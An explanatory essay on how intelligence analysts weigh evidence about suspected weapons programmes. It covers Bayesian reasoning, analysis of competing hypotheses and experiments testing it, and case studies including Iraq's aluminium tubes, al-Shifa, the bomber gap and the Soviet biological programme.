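An analyst usually has several indicators, which rarely carry the same weight and may point in different directions. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to combine them. The analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, estimates how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, and multiplies the two numbers. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives new probabilities that add up to 100%. For an explanation H and evidence E,

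P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / sum of P(E given H) × P(H) over all explanations

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst initially assigns a 70% probability that a state's nuclear programme is civilian (with or without latency), 25% that the state is hedging and 5% that it is building. Inspectors then find more enriched uranium than the state's reactors could use, and later find parts made specifically for a weapon.

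| | Civilian | Hedging | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of having a stock beyond civilian need | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Probability after finding the stock | 16% | 67% | 18% |
| Chance of having weapon-specific parts | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| Probability after finding the parts as well | 1% | 35% | 65% |

Of 1,000 hypothetical states, 700 would be civilian, 250 hedging and 50 building. The surplus stock would appear in 35 of the civilian states, 150 of the hedgers and 40 of the builders, or 225 states in all. Builders would make up 18% of those 225. About 43 of the 225 would also have the parts, and 28 of those 43 would be builders.

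The surplus stock is strong evidence against the civilian explanation, because a hedger is 12 times as likely to have one as a civilian state. But it barely separates building from hedging, since a builder is only 1.33 times as likely to have one as a hedger. The parts separate them better, because a builder is seven times as likely to have them as a hedger. The odds of building against hedging start at 1 to 5, and multiplying them by 1.33 and then by 7 gives about 1.9 to 1. The order of the two discoveries doesn't affect the result.

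Analysts can use the same arithmetic to judge the value of a search before anyone carries it out. If inspectors who had found the stock could establish that the state had no weapon-specific parts, the probability of building would fall from 18% to about 7%. A search that could move the estimate to either 7% or 65% is well worth making. Whether 65% would justify any action also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

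The example also assumes that the parts are known to exist, but an analyst often has only a report of them. Suppose a source reports parts in 90% of the cases where they exist and in 5% of the cases where they don't. Given such a report, the probability that the state is building the capability would be 54%, not 65%. Few states have such parts, so even a low rate of false reports removes much of the report's value.

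### Where the starting probabilities come from

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the starting probability of building had been 1% in the example, with the difference going to the civilian explanation, the final probability would have been 27%. With a starting probability of 15%, it would have been 85%. Analysts who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore still reach different conclusions because they started from different probabilities.

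A starting probability can come from the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses a dataset by the political scientist Christopher Way that separates exploring nuclear weapons from pursuing them. A state is exploring if it seriously considers building the weapons, and pursuing if it takes important steps, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology with no other use.

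Miller lists 28 states that had a power reactor operating or under construction and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Four of them, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, had explored the option. Another 17 states pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, but only seven obtained them. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in just five of the 17 (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan).

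These counts suggest that 5 of the 33 states that began with nuclear energy, or about 15%, went on to pursue a weapon, but two of the five are doubtful cases. Iran had suspended construction of its reactor when its weapons programme began, and scholars debate whether Argentina ever intended to acquire weapons. Leaving Iran out and counting Argentina as a state that never pursued weapons would reduce the rate to 3 out of 32, or 9%.

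The choice of comparison group matters even more than these codings. If an analyst compares the state with the 17 that pursued weapons, the success rate is 41%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on how one defines the group. For a nuclear programme, the group could reasonably be all states with reactors, all states with enrichment plants, or all states with a powerful enemy.

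The record is also incomplete, because a state that secretly began a weapons programme and then gave it up may appear as one that never tried. Miller cites Scott Kemp's research showing that most countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and expected any Iraqi weapon to depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely without other countries knowing.

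Levite's point that American policy helped produce past restraint also applies to these counts. In the 1970s the United States succeeded, at least in part, in blocking exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in attaching stricter safeguards to them. Miller argues that states with nuclear energy programmes attract this kind of scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions. If that pressure weakened, the old base rate would be too low.

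Analysts can easily miss two further adjustments. Miller's counts cover whole decades, but an analyst wants to know what a state is doing now. A state that pursued a weapon for ten of its 50 years with reactors was building for only a fifth of that time. The analyst may also be examining the state because it has surplus uranium. If the comparison group consists of states with surplus uranium, the starting probability already reflects the surplus, and the analyst should not count it again as evidence.

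No single base rate is clearly right, so it is better to test a range. In the invented example, with the base rate for hedging fixed at 25%, building ends up more likely than hedging if its own base rate is above about 2.7%. An analyst can defend that conclusion without defending the exact figure of 5%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Analysts can multiply likelihoods in this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the explanation. If a second report of the weapon-specific parts arrives and the analyst treats it as a new discovery with the same probabilities as before, the probability of building rises from 65% to 93%. But if both reports came from one source repeating itself, the probability should stay at 65%.

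This mistake is easy to make because one source's claim can reach an analyst through several agencies or allied governments, each of which has rewritten it. The analyst should ask how likely the second report was, given that the first already existed. If the second source would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is one. If the second report is equally likely to be a repeat or independent, the probability of building rises to 74%.

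A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each fact is a point with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which facts directly influence which others. In the example, an arrow would run from the state's purpose to the weapon parts, another from the parts to what the source knows, and one from there to each of the two reports. Because both reports depend on the same source, the calculation automatically gives the second one little weight.

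A network also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten yes-or-no indicators that might all influence one another would require 1,023 probabilities for each explanation. If they were independent, ten would be enough, but assuming independence can lead to double counting. A network in which each indicator depends on at most one other needs no more than 20.

Around 2010, researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published a Bayesian network for estimating how likely a state was to pursue nuclear weapons. It combined nuclear capability with political, economic, security and psychological factors. Such models make experts' assumptions visible, so others can change one and see how the estimate changes. But with so few historical weapons programmes to learn from, most of the probabilities must come from expert judgement, and a precise output can make them look better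 founded than they are. A network also leaves out any route to a weapon that its designers did not think of. One built on the CIA's 1983 assumptions about Iraq would have given far too much weight to the lack of a reactor.

### Signals and indices

An indicator's value also depends on whether the actor could have arranged for others to see it. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis divided evidence about other states into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a promise. Honest and dishonest governments can send the same signal. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions, so it carries some evidence of its own truth.

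A president's speech about peaceful energy is a signal with a likelihood ratio close to one, because nearly every government would give one. Particles of highly enriched uranium on a wipe taken inside a plant are closer to an index, because an operator cannot easily change what the machines have done. But Jervis recognised that an actor who learns which indices others rely on can try to manipulate them. For example, a state that knows others use satellites to look for test sites could dig a shaft it doesn't intend to use.

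Faking makes an indicator more likely to appear when the explanation it supports is false. Suppose some hedgers in the invented example made weapon parts just to be noticed, so that 30% of hedgers had them instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio between building and hedging would fall from 7 to 2.3, and the final probability of building from 65% to 38%.

An expensive indicator is harder to fake, but it helps distinguish between kinds of actor only if one would have to give up more than another to produce it. A new enrichment hall is equally expensive for hedgers and builders. A builder that admitted inspectors to every workshop would lose its secret, while an actor with nothing to hide would lose much less. Admitting inspectors therefore raises the probability that a state is not building.

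States can also mislead by choosing which true facts to show. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu examine how countries such as China and Russia selectively disclose advanced military capabilities to make rivals reassess their strength. They identify three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to compensate for battlefield weakness. In the third case, an impressive display may be evidence that the state is weak.

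When a state chooses to reveal an item, the analyst should multiply the chance that it has the item by the chance that it would show it, for hedgers and builders separately. Suppose 10% of hedgers have weapon parts, and 80% of those would display them to strengthen their bargaining position. Suppose 70% of builders have parts, but only 10% of those would display them. Then 8% of hedgers and 7% of builders would display parts, so a public display would slightly favour hedging. If inspectors had found the same parts without the state's help, the discovery would favour building by seven to one.

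### The firewall's scoring algorithm

Dalton and colleagues tried to reduce the role of individual judgement by writing fixed rules for combining indicators. Their algorithm scores latent capability and compatibility separately and includes activities in the fuel cycle, weapons research, delivery systems and militarization. They designed it to warn of the ability to make a single nuclear device.

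The capability score measures how much of the work required for a weapon a country has done. It weights each activity by its usefulness for a weapon and counts how far the activity has progressed. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon required three activities with usefulness scores of 5, 3 and 2. A country that had finished the first, half-finished the second and not begun the third would score (5 + 1.5 + 0)/10, or 65%.

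The algorithm scores compatibility by averaging the analyst's judgements of each activity's stated purpose, giving more weight to activities that are more useful for a weapon. If the country's finished activity scored 0.9 and its half-finished one 0.4, the weighted average would be (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4)/8, or about 0.71. Dalton and colleagues expect incompatibility to be the more useful warning while a country is still a few years from a weapon. Once it is closer, both scores matter.

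A weighted average would miss that some activities are more worrying together than apart. Dalton and colleagues therefore identified pairs of activities with a non-linear effect, which change the score more together than they would separately. The score thus includes the firewall's test of cohesion, or links between separate projects.

When analysts apply Bayes' rule, ignoring the links between indicators can make evidence look too weak as well as too strong. Suppose 30% of states without a weapons programme have each of two activities, independently, so 9% have both. Suppose 60% of states with a programme have each activity and 55% have both, because one is of little use without the other. Treating the activities as independent gives a likelihood ratio of four for the pair, but the correct ratio is about six.

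Dalton and colleagues withhold the details of the pairs, partly to make the system harder to cheat, so outsiders cannot check whether the pairs are the right ones. They refined the algorithm against historical cases but describe it as a proof of concept that still needs rigorous statistical testing, which their project lacked the resources to do. Such testing would be difficult anyway, because rules with many adjustable weights can be made to fit a few dozen past programmes without predicting the next one well.

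Some of the framework's background factors also overlap. One is whether a country has had a clean record with the IAEA over the past decade, and another is whether the agency has referred it to the UN Security Council. A single serious dispute would count against the country on both, which is mild double counting.

The scores are not probabilities either, so a compatibility score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that the programme is peaceful. To convert the score into a probability, an analyst would need to know how often peaceful programmes and weapons programmes get such a score. The algorithm is better suited to starting a discussion or tracking a trend.

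### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies more often use a method that avoids explicit probabilities. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. American and British agencies made more use of structured methods like this one after failures such as the misjudgement of Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war. ACH has eight steps:

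1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that does not help separate the explanations.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each explanation and provisionally prefer the one with the fewest.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or had another meaning.
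7. Report the conclusion, including the likelihood of the alternatives.
8. Identify future events that would support or undermine it.

In the invented example, an analyst might rate the surplus stock as inconsistent with a civilian programme (−1) and consistent with the other two explanations (0). The analyst might rate the weapon parts as very inconsistent with a civilian programme (−2), inconsistent with hedging (−1) and consistent with building (0). The totals would be −3 for civilian, −1 for hedging and 0 for building, so an analyst using ACH would favour building.

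Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would favour building just as clearly if building had been extremely unlikely to begin with, because it gives no weight to how plausible each explanation was beforehand. The US National Academies mention this as a possible objection to the method. If the starting probability of building were 0.5%, Bayes' rule would make hedging 83% likely after both discoveries and building only 15%. ACH also ignores supporting evidence when it adds up the scores, so an explanation that predicted nine findings and missed one can lose to one that predicted nothing in particular.

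In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls his method "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgement. Few people had tested whether it made the judgements more accurate.

### Testing the method on analysts

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half received a half-day of training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the rest could work however they liked.

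The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he belonged to the tribe with 30% of the population and a 31% probability that he belonged to the largest tribe.

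| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
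| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst wrote down enough to judge. ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate, and both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ACH group neglected the population shares, which matters particularly for nuclear programmes because base rates strongly affect the answer there. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to rely on inconsistent evidence alone, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it more than as Heuer designed it.

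A trial of this size could miss a modest improvement, and analysts do not have exact percentages when they work on real intelligence problems. Dhami and colleagues reply that this task should have been easier to solve with ACH than real ones, since all the explanations and evidence were available and none of the evidence was false.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence and a larger group of 227 Canadian graduates, who were not intelligence analysts. Participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had a background check, described in words such as "likely", and two informants with different reliability ratings. The researchers first asked each participant what probabilities these words and ratings stood for, so they could apply Bayes' rule to the participant's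 own numbers.

In one illustration, a background check makes a suspect 75% likely to be a street artist. An informant who is right 55% of the time agrees, which raises the probability only to 79%. Another informant, who is right 95% of the time, then says the suspect is in a gang, which lowers it to 16%. The participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule implies. On average, the rule would have put their answers 33 percentage points from 50%, but their actual answers were only 13 points away after the researchers rescaled each pair to add up to 100%.

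ACH did not reduce this excessive caution. Both groups chose the explanation favored by Bayes' rule in only about 65% of cases. When the researchers presented the same case with the roles reversed, answers differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small gap at the edge of statistical significance. People using ACH also gave worthless evidence about 30% as much weight as perfectly reliable evidence.

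Other tests have been similarly discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel report that in Whitesmith's 2019 test, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience of analysis. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias when people worked alone or in groups with differing views. All the groups used a version of ACH, so the experiment could not show whether the method itself helped.

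### What improves the estimates

Teaching analysts to use Bayes' rule has had mixed results. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a short lesson in laying out a problem as a tree of cases, like the 1,000 imaginary states above. The share who consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. But Mandel tested them immediately after the lesson, so the result does not show how long the improvement lasted.

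Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that took people through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with related pieces of evidence. People using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with a separate row for each item may encourage this, because it has no place to record that two rows have the same origin.

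Correcting people's estimates improved accuracy much more. One correction adjusts each person's probabilities so that they add up to 100%. In a simple version, probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% for three explanations would become 40%, 33% and 27%. The other correction combines several people's estimates, which cancels out some of their individual errors. Combining estimates from before people used ACH gave more accurate results than combining estimates from afterwards.

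An agency could still keep the ACH table as a record of its reasoning but change what goes into it. Britain's Defence Intelligence has partly done this. Dhami and colleagues report that its handbook tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if an explanation were true, which is the quantity Bayes' rule uses. The handbook then tells them to add the scores, although probabilities should be multiplied. Adding would be correct if the scores were logarithms of the probabilities. The table would also need a row for the starting probabilities, and reports from the same source should share one row.

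Averaging several analysts' estimates does not remove the need for that last change. If ten analysts have all read the same false report, their estimates will err in the same direction, and so will the average.

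## How the inference has gone wrong

In November 1990 American intelligence agencies underestimated a large Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, judging that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s. In October 2002, partly because analysts remembered that mistake, most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its programme when no such programme existed.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, outsiders could see Iraq's declared nuclear programme, which IAEA inspectors visited, and its steady purchases abroad. Many of the purchases were plausibly for the conventional arms industry Iraq was also building, which needed machine tools and strong metals. The Robb–Silberman commission's *Case Study* (2005) reports that US intelligence agencies had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme and took this as a reason to think a bomb was years away.

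After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium at once. German engineers had brought it European centrifuge designs in 1988, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had also used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned as inefficient.

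One warning came in March 1990, when British customs officers at Heathrow seized capacitors bound for Iraq that were suitable for detonating a nuclear weapon. The capacitors suggested that Iraq was working on a weapon but did not indicate where it would get fissile material, which the CIA had long expected to come from a foreign reactor.

An analyst who finds no programme should ask how likely the search was to find one if it existed. This means listing every technical route, including those an advanced country would consider obsolete, and checking whether anyone has looked for each.

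### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6 aluminium, a very strong alloy. Each was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Tubes like these can serve as centrifuge rotors, so UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose. That June, foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000, which gave analysts samples.

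The CIA published its first assessment in April 2001, before the seizure, and concluded that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The Department of Energy, which has most of the American government's nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. Its analysts noted that the tubes were only half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and thought they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. By May they had found a weapon that matched the tubes, the Nasser 81 artillery rocket, which Iraq had copied from an Italian air-launched rocket, the Medusa.

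In a prewar intelligence note, the Department of Energy pointed out that Iraq had declared to the UN in 1996 more than 65,000 tubes very similar to the ones it was now trying to buy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the declared rocket tubes had exactly the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness as the new ones.

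All the agencies agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors, but they disagreed about whether it would choose to. The Energy Department's experts objected that the walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. Iraq would also have had to abandon a better centrifuge design, for which it already had full drawings, and restart development. The CIA accepted that the tubes would be a step backward but pointed out that Iraq had successfully used outdated enrichment methods before the 1991 war. That lesson was sound, but in this case it made it seem believable that Iraq would choose tubes poorly suited to centrifuges.

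The Defense Intelligence Agency (2001) sided with the CIA, judging that the tubes could be for rockets but that their specifications were consistent with earlier Iraqi centrifuge designs. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restarting its enrichment programme, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

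The table compares the main supporting arguments with what the two inquiries found.

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | More expensive than a rocket needs | Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries have used it in rockets |
| Precision | Greater than in American rockets | Lower than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which suggested a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
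| Secrecy | Iraq concealed that it was the buyer | Iraq used front companies even for goods it could import legally |
| Quantity | Iraq often bought extra to allow for rejects | 60,000 tubes would supply about six years of rocket production |
| Saddam Hussein's interest | He was following the purchase | The claim came from one foreign report, which did not mention a nuclear use |

There was also no clear evidence that Iraq was acquiring the other parts of a centrifuge. To make 32,000 rotors from the tubes, Iraq would have needed 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings, but the Senate committee saw no reports that it was trying to buy them. Iraq was looking for magnets and balancing machines, which a centrifuge programme could use. But no report showed that these were for nuclear work, and the magnets were probably for missiles.

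### How the mistake survived expert review

The CIA's confidence grew when the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the center's analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 and had not read the Energy Department's reports. The CIA then asked outside contractors for their opinion and gave them a stack of documents that included the center's analysis. The contractors reported the next day that the tubes seemed wrong for rockets, without consulting the Energy Department about the documents. The apparently separate expert opinions against the rocket explanation therefore depended heavily on the center's mistake.

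Other experts had little chance to correct it. The CIA produced at least nine more assessments mentioning the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, but most went only to senior policymakers. The agency's director testified that he had not heard of the dispute until September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

The CIA also missed a simple way to test the rocket explanation. In September 2002 an officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's exact specifications, but the agency rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. One of its centrifuge analysts told the Senate committee that he had twice tried and failed to get information about the rocket from a foreign government.

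The CIA had a contractor spin the tubes at high speed. In January 2003 it reported that one had run at the target speed for two hours. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, showed that in 31 tests only one tube had reached the target speed without visible damage, and it had lasted 65 minutes. Energy Department experts found even this result unconvincing, because a working centrifuge has to run continuously for years. When the committee asked why the CIA had not involved them, its analyst said the agency was trying "to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

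Some analysts went further and treated contrary evidence as support. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story, and they attributed the lack of other evidence of a nuclear programme to Iraq's skill at deception. The Robb–Silberman commission concluded that the centrifuge theory "literally could not be disproved". Even an analysis of competing hypotheses would not have helped analysts who dismissed every fact that pointed to rockets as deception. They needed to decide in advance what Iraq would do differently if the tubes were for rockets.

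The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing the magnets, the balancing machines and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The documents behind those reports were crude forgeries. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. One of the department's analysts later admitted that the department had not wanted to contradict the majority on the eve of war. Only the State Department's bureau rejected both the claim about the tubes and the broader conclusion.

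### What the tubes were for

The IAEA reached the right answer before the war. Its inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets at the Nasser plant and traced the changes in the tubes' specifications through Iraqi paperwork. In March 2003, the month American forces invaded, its director general told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets.

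The Iraq Survey Group agreed in 2004 and explained why the specifications were so strict. A committee formed in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate had ruled that the mass of the rocket bodies could vary by only 30 grams. Some engineers tightened the requirements further to look effective or to avoid blame, since anyone responsible for faulty tubes could have been jailed until they repaid the cost. The tubes had a protective coating and were carefully packed because earlier ones had corroded outdoors.

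In January 2003 the Iraqi army approved looser specifications for tubes made at home, while Iraqi buyers were still looking abroad for more precise ones. The survey group blamed this inconsistency on bureaucracy and fear of senior officials. That is believable, and the group found no sign of a project to build a centrifuge around such tubes. Still, the inconsistency shows that analysts should not expect even the correct explanation to account neatly for every detail.

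The Iraq Survey Group also found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It concluded in its key findings that Saddam Hussein hoped to recreate Iraq's weapons capability once sanctions ended. The analysts had therefore judged his intentions more accurately than Iraq's activities.

Both American inquiries concluded that the evidence available before the war had pointed to rockets. The commission blamed poor analysis and a shortage of intelligence, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the ground centre's work on the alloy a serious lapse.

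The most useful check from this case is to compare the item with the exact specifications of the closest known product that has another purpose. Asking only whether an item could serve the suspected purpose is too weak a test, because many dual-use items could. The rocket explanation predicted the tubes' length, diameter, wall thickness and alloy, while the centrifuge explanation needed a special argument for nearly every one.

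### A soil sample from Sudan

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier. The main physical evidence against the factory was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected nearby. A laboratory had found that it contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also had reports linking the factory to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, through Sudan's military industry.

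American officials concluded that the factory was involved in making chemical weapons. The innocent explanation was that it made medicines and the test result was misleading. The chemical in the soil could have come from somewhere else, or the laboratory could have mistaken a similar compound for it. Some officials said at first that they knew of no medicines the factory produced, although it was an important supplier in Sudan and had a UN-approved contract to sell veterinary medicine to Iraq.

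No public evidence has since shown that al-Shifa made chemical weapons or their ingredients. Tests commissioned by the owner's lawyers found no trace of the chemical at the site, and the United States released the owner's frozen assets in 1999. Senior officials from the Clinton administration continued to defend the strike, so it is fairer to call the accusation unproven than disproved.

The inference depended heavily on one sample collected by one agent, which was a warning sign. Before acting on such a result, an analyst can ask for a second sample, taken by someone else and tested in another laboratory. If 2% of clean sites gave a false positive and the two errors were independent, only 0.04% would do so twice. The analyst can also check whether local pharmacies stock the factory's products. If they do, the factory has real customers, though it may also make something else.

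### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s the United States feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range bombers. In 1955 foreign observers in Moscow had seen impressive formations of a new jet bomber, the Bison, though the Soviets probably flew some of the same aircraft past twice. American analysts also knew that the Soviets had large aircraft plants that could build many more.

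American estimates assumed that Soviet bomber plants would produce at close to full capacity, although a large plant could have been a reserve, or the Soviet leaders could have planned to switch to other products. Forecasts for about 1960 ran to several hundred heavy bombers, and some reached 800. Allen Dulles, who directed the CIA at the time, later explained that the evidence had shown what Soviet industry could build if its leaders wanted. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in the early 1960s, and its leaders had put more of their effort into missiles.

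In July 1956, American U-2 photographs of nine Soviet bomber bases showed no Bison bombers at any of them, an early sign that the forecasts were too high. CIA analysts who studied the bombers' serial numbers also concluded that production was lower than the Air Force believed. The agencies cut their forecasts over the next few years.

A forecast based on plant capacity gives only an upper limit on output. An analyst can test whether an actor will approach that limit by looking for preparations to use the extra output. Several hundred bombers, for example, would have needed crews, long runways and tanker aircraft, and the Soviet Union would have had to start preparing these well before the last bomber was finished.

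### The Soviet biological programme

Spare capacity was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme's preparation for war. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but in the early 1970s it also created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be a civilian biotechnology organisation. Some of its plants made ordinary products in peacetime and kept extra capacity ready to make biological weapons if war approached.

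The civilian explanation for Soviet biological plants was easy to believe because the country needed vaccines, antibiotics and animal feed. In the 1980s the United States publicly accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments concentrated on military sites and badly underestimated the civilian side of the programme. Its scale became much clearer in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the wider programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

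An anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had been a serious warning. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Researchers who visited after the Soviet Union collapsed found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military biological facility. Foreigners could not map the cases in 1979, but they knew the outbreak had happened near that facility.

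Measuring a plant's output would not have exposed this kind of preparation. At Al Hakam in Iraq, imports of growth media revealed that a supposed feed factory had been making something else, but a standby plant might buy almost nothing unusual until it began wartime production. An analyst therefore has to ask why a civilian plant keeps capacity it does not use, and who pays for it. Governments sometimes pay vaccine makers to keep reserve capacity in case of an epidemic, but a company with that explanation should be able to show a contract, and its idle equipment should suit the vaccine it is supposed to make.

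### Feared weapons that had less effect than expected

Analysts who correctly judge that a capability is spreading can still be wrong about what will follow. Wes Spain, in a chapter on "dogs that haven't barked" in the volume edited by Davis and Nacht, asks why some feared threats provoke a strong reaction but never materialise. His examples are biological threats and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. He argues that individuals and institutions have incentives to exaggerate some dangers and ignore others, and that dramatic scenarios can overwhelm sober analysis.

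Portable anti-aircraft missiles are a good test because they have no civilian use, so there is little doubt about their purpose. Countries have made more than a million since the 1960s, and armed groups have obtained thousands. In 2002 attackers fired two at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya. Both missed, but the attack strengthened fears of a campaign against civil aviation. The US State Department has counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit since the 1970s, with more than 800 deaths. But most of those attacks were in war zones, and the feared campaign against airliners elsewhere has not happened.

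One explanation is that having missiles was a poor predictor of using them, because a group also needs a working missile, a trained operator, a suitable firing position and a reason to prefer this kind of attack. Another is that the warnings worked, since governments destroyed tens of thousands of surplus missiles and tightened airport security. The lack of attacks fits both explanations, but comparing places with strong and weak protection could help distinguish them.

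A forecaster can prepare for this problem by writing down what should happen by a certain date if the fear is justified. For portable missiles, the forecaster could have predicted a specific number of attempted attacks outside war zones within five years. If far fewer occurred, the forecaster would have to lower the estimate or show evidence that prevention was the reason.

### Whose experience an estimate relies on

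Even honest experts with good information can disagree about how close a state is to a weapon. Levite and Dalton attribute part of this to "legitimate biases", which lead experts to attach different values to the same variables. Foreign experts tend to judge a programme by their own country's practice. The American ground centre did this when it compared Iraq's tubes with American rockets and treated the tubes' extra precision as a sign of another purpose. A rocket engineer at the Defense Department gave the Senate committee a simpler explanation, which was that people without decades of experience tend to ask for more precision than they need.

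People inside a programme know their own part well but may never have assembled a whole weapon, so they can underestimate the remaining work. They may also understate difficulties to win approval from their leaders, or inflate their progress for personal or institutional gain. Iraq's nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein more than they could deliver, and the Iraq Survey Group heard that the rocket engineers often made false claims to please their superiors.

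Insiders who do not know that a foreign service has sabotaged their equipment may set schedules that are too short, while foreign experts who know about the sabotage may overestimate the delay it caused. Political leaders add another distortion when they exaggerate or downplay a danger to serve other aims.

These biases can pass from one group to the other. If a foreign intelligence service obtains a scientist's confidential promise to finish a bomb in two years, the document may be genuine but the date impossible. Analysts should ask what the scientist stood to gain from the promise and compare earlier promises with what the programme produced.

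Foreign experts can check for their own bias by preparing two timetables, one based on their own country's standards of safety and reliability and the other on the lowest standards the state might accept for a first weapon. If the first gave 18 months and the second six, reporting only the longer figure would hide the possibility of a weapon within six months, which matters most to a government deciding how soon to act.

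## Inspections and declarations that reduce ambiguity

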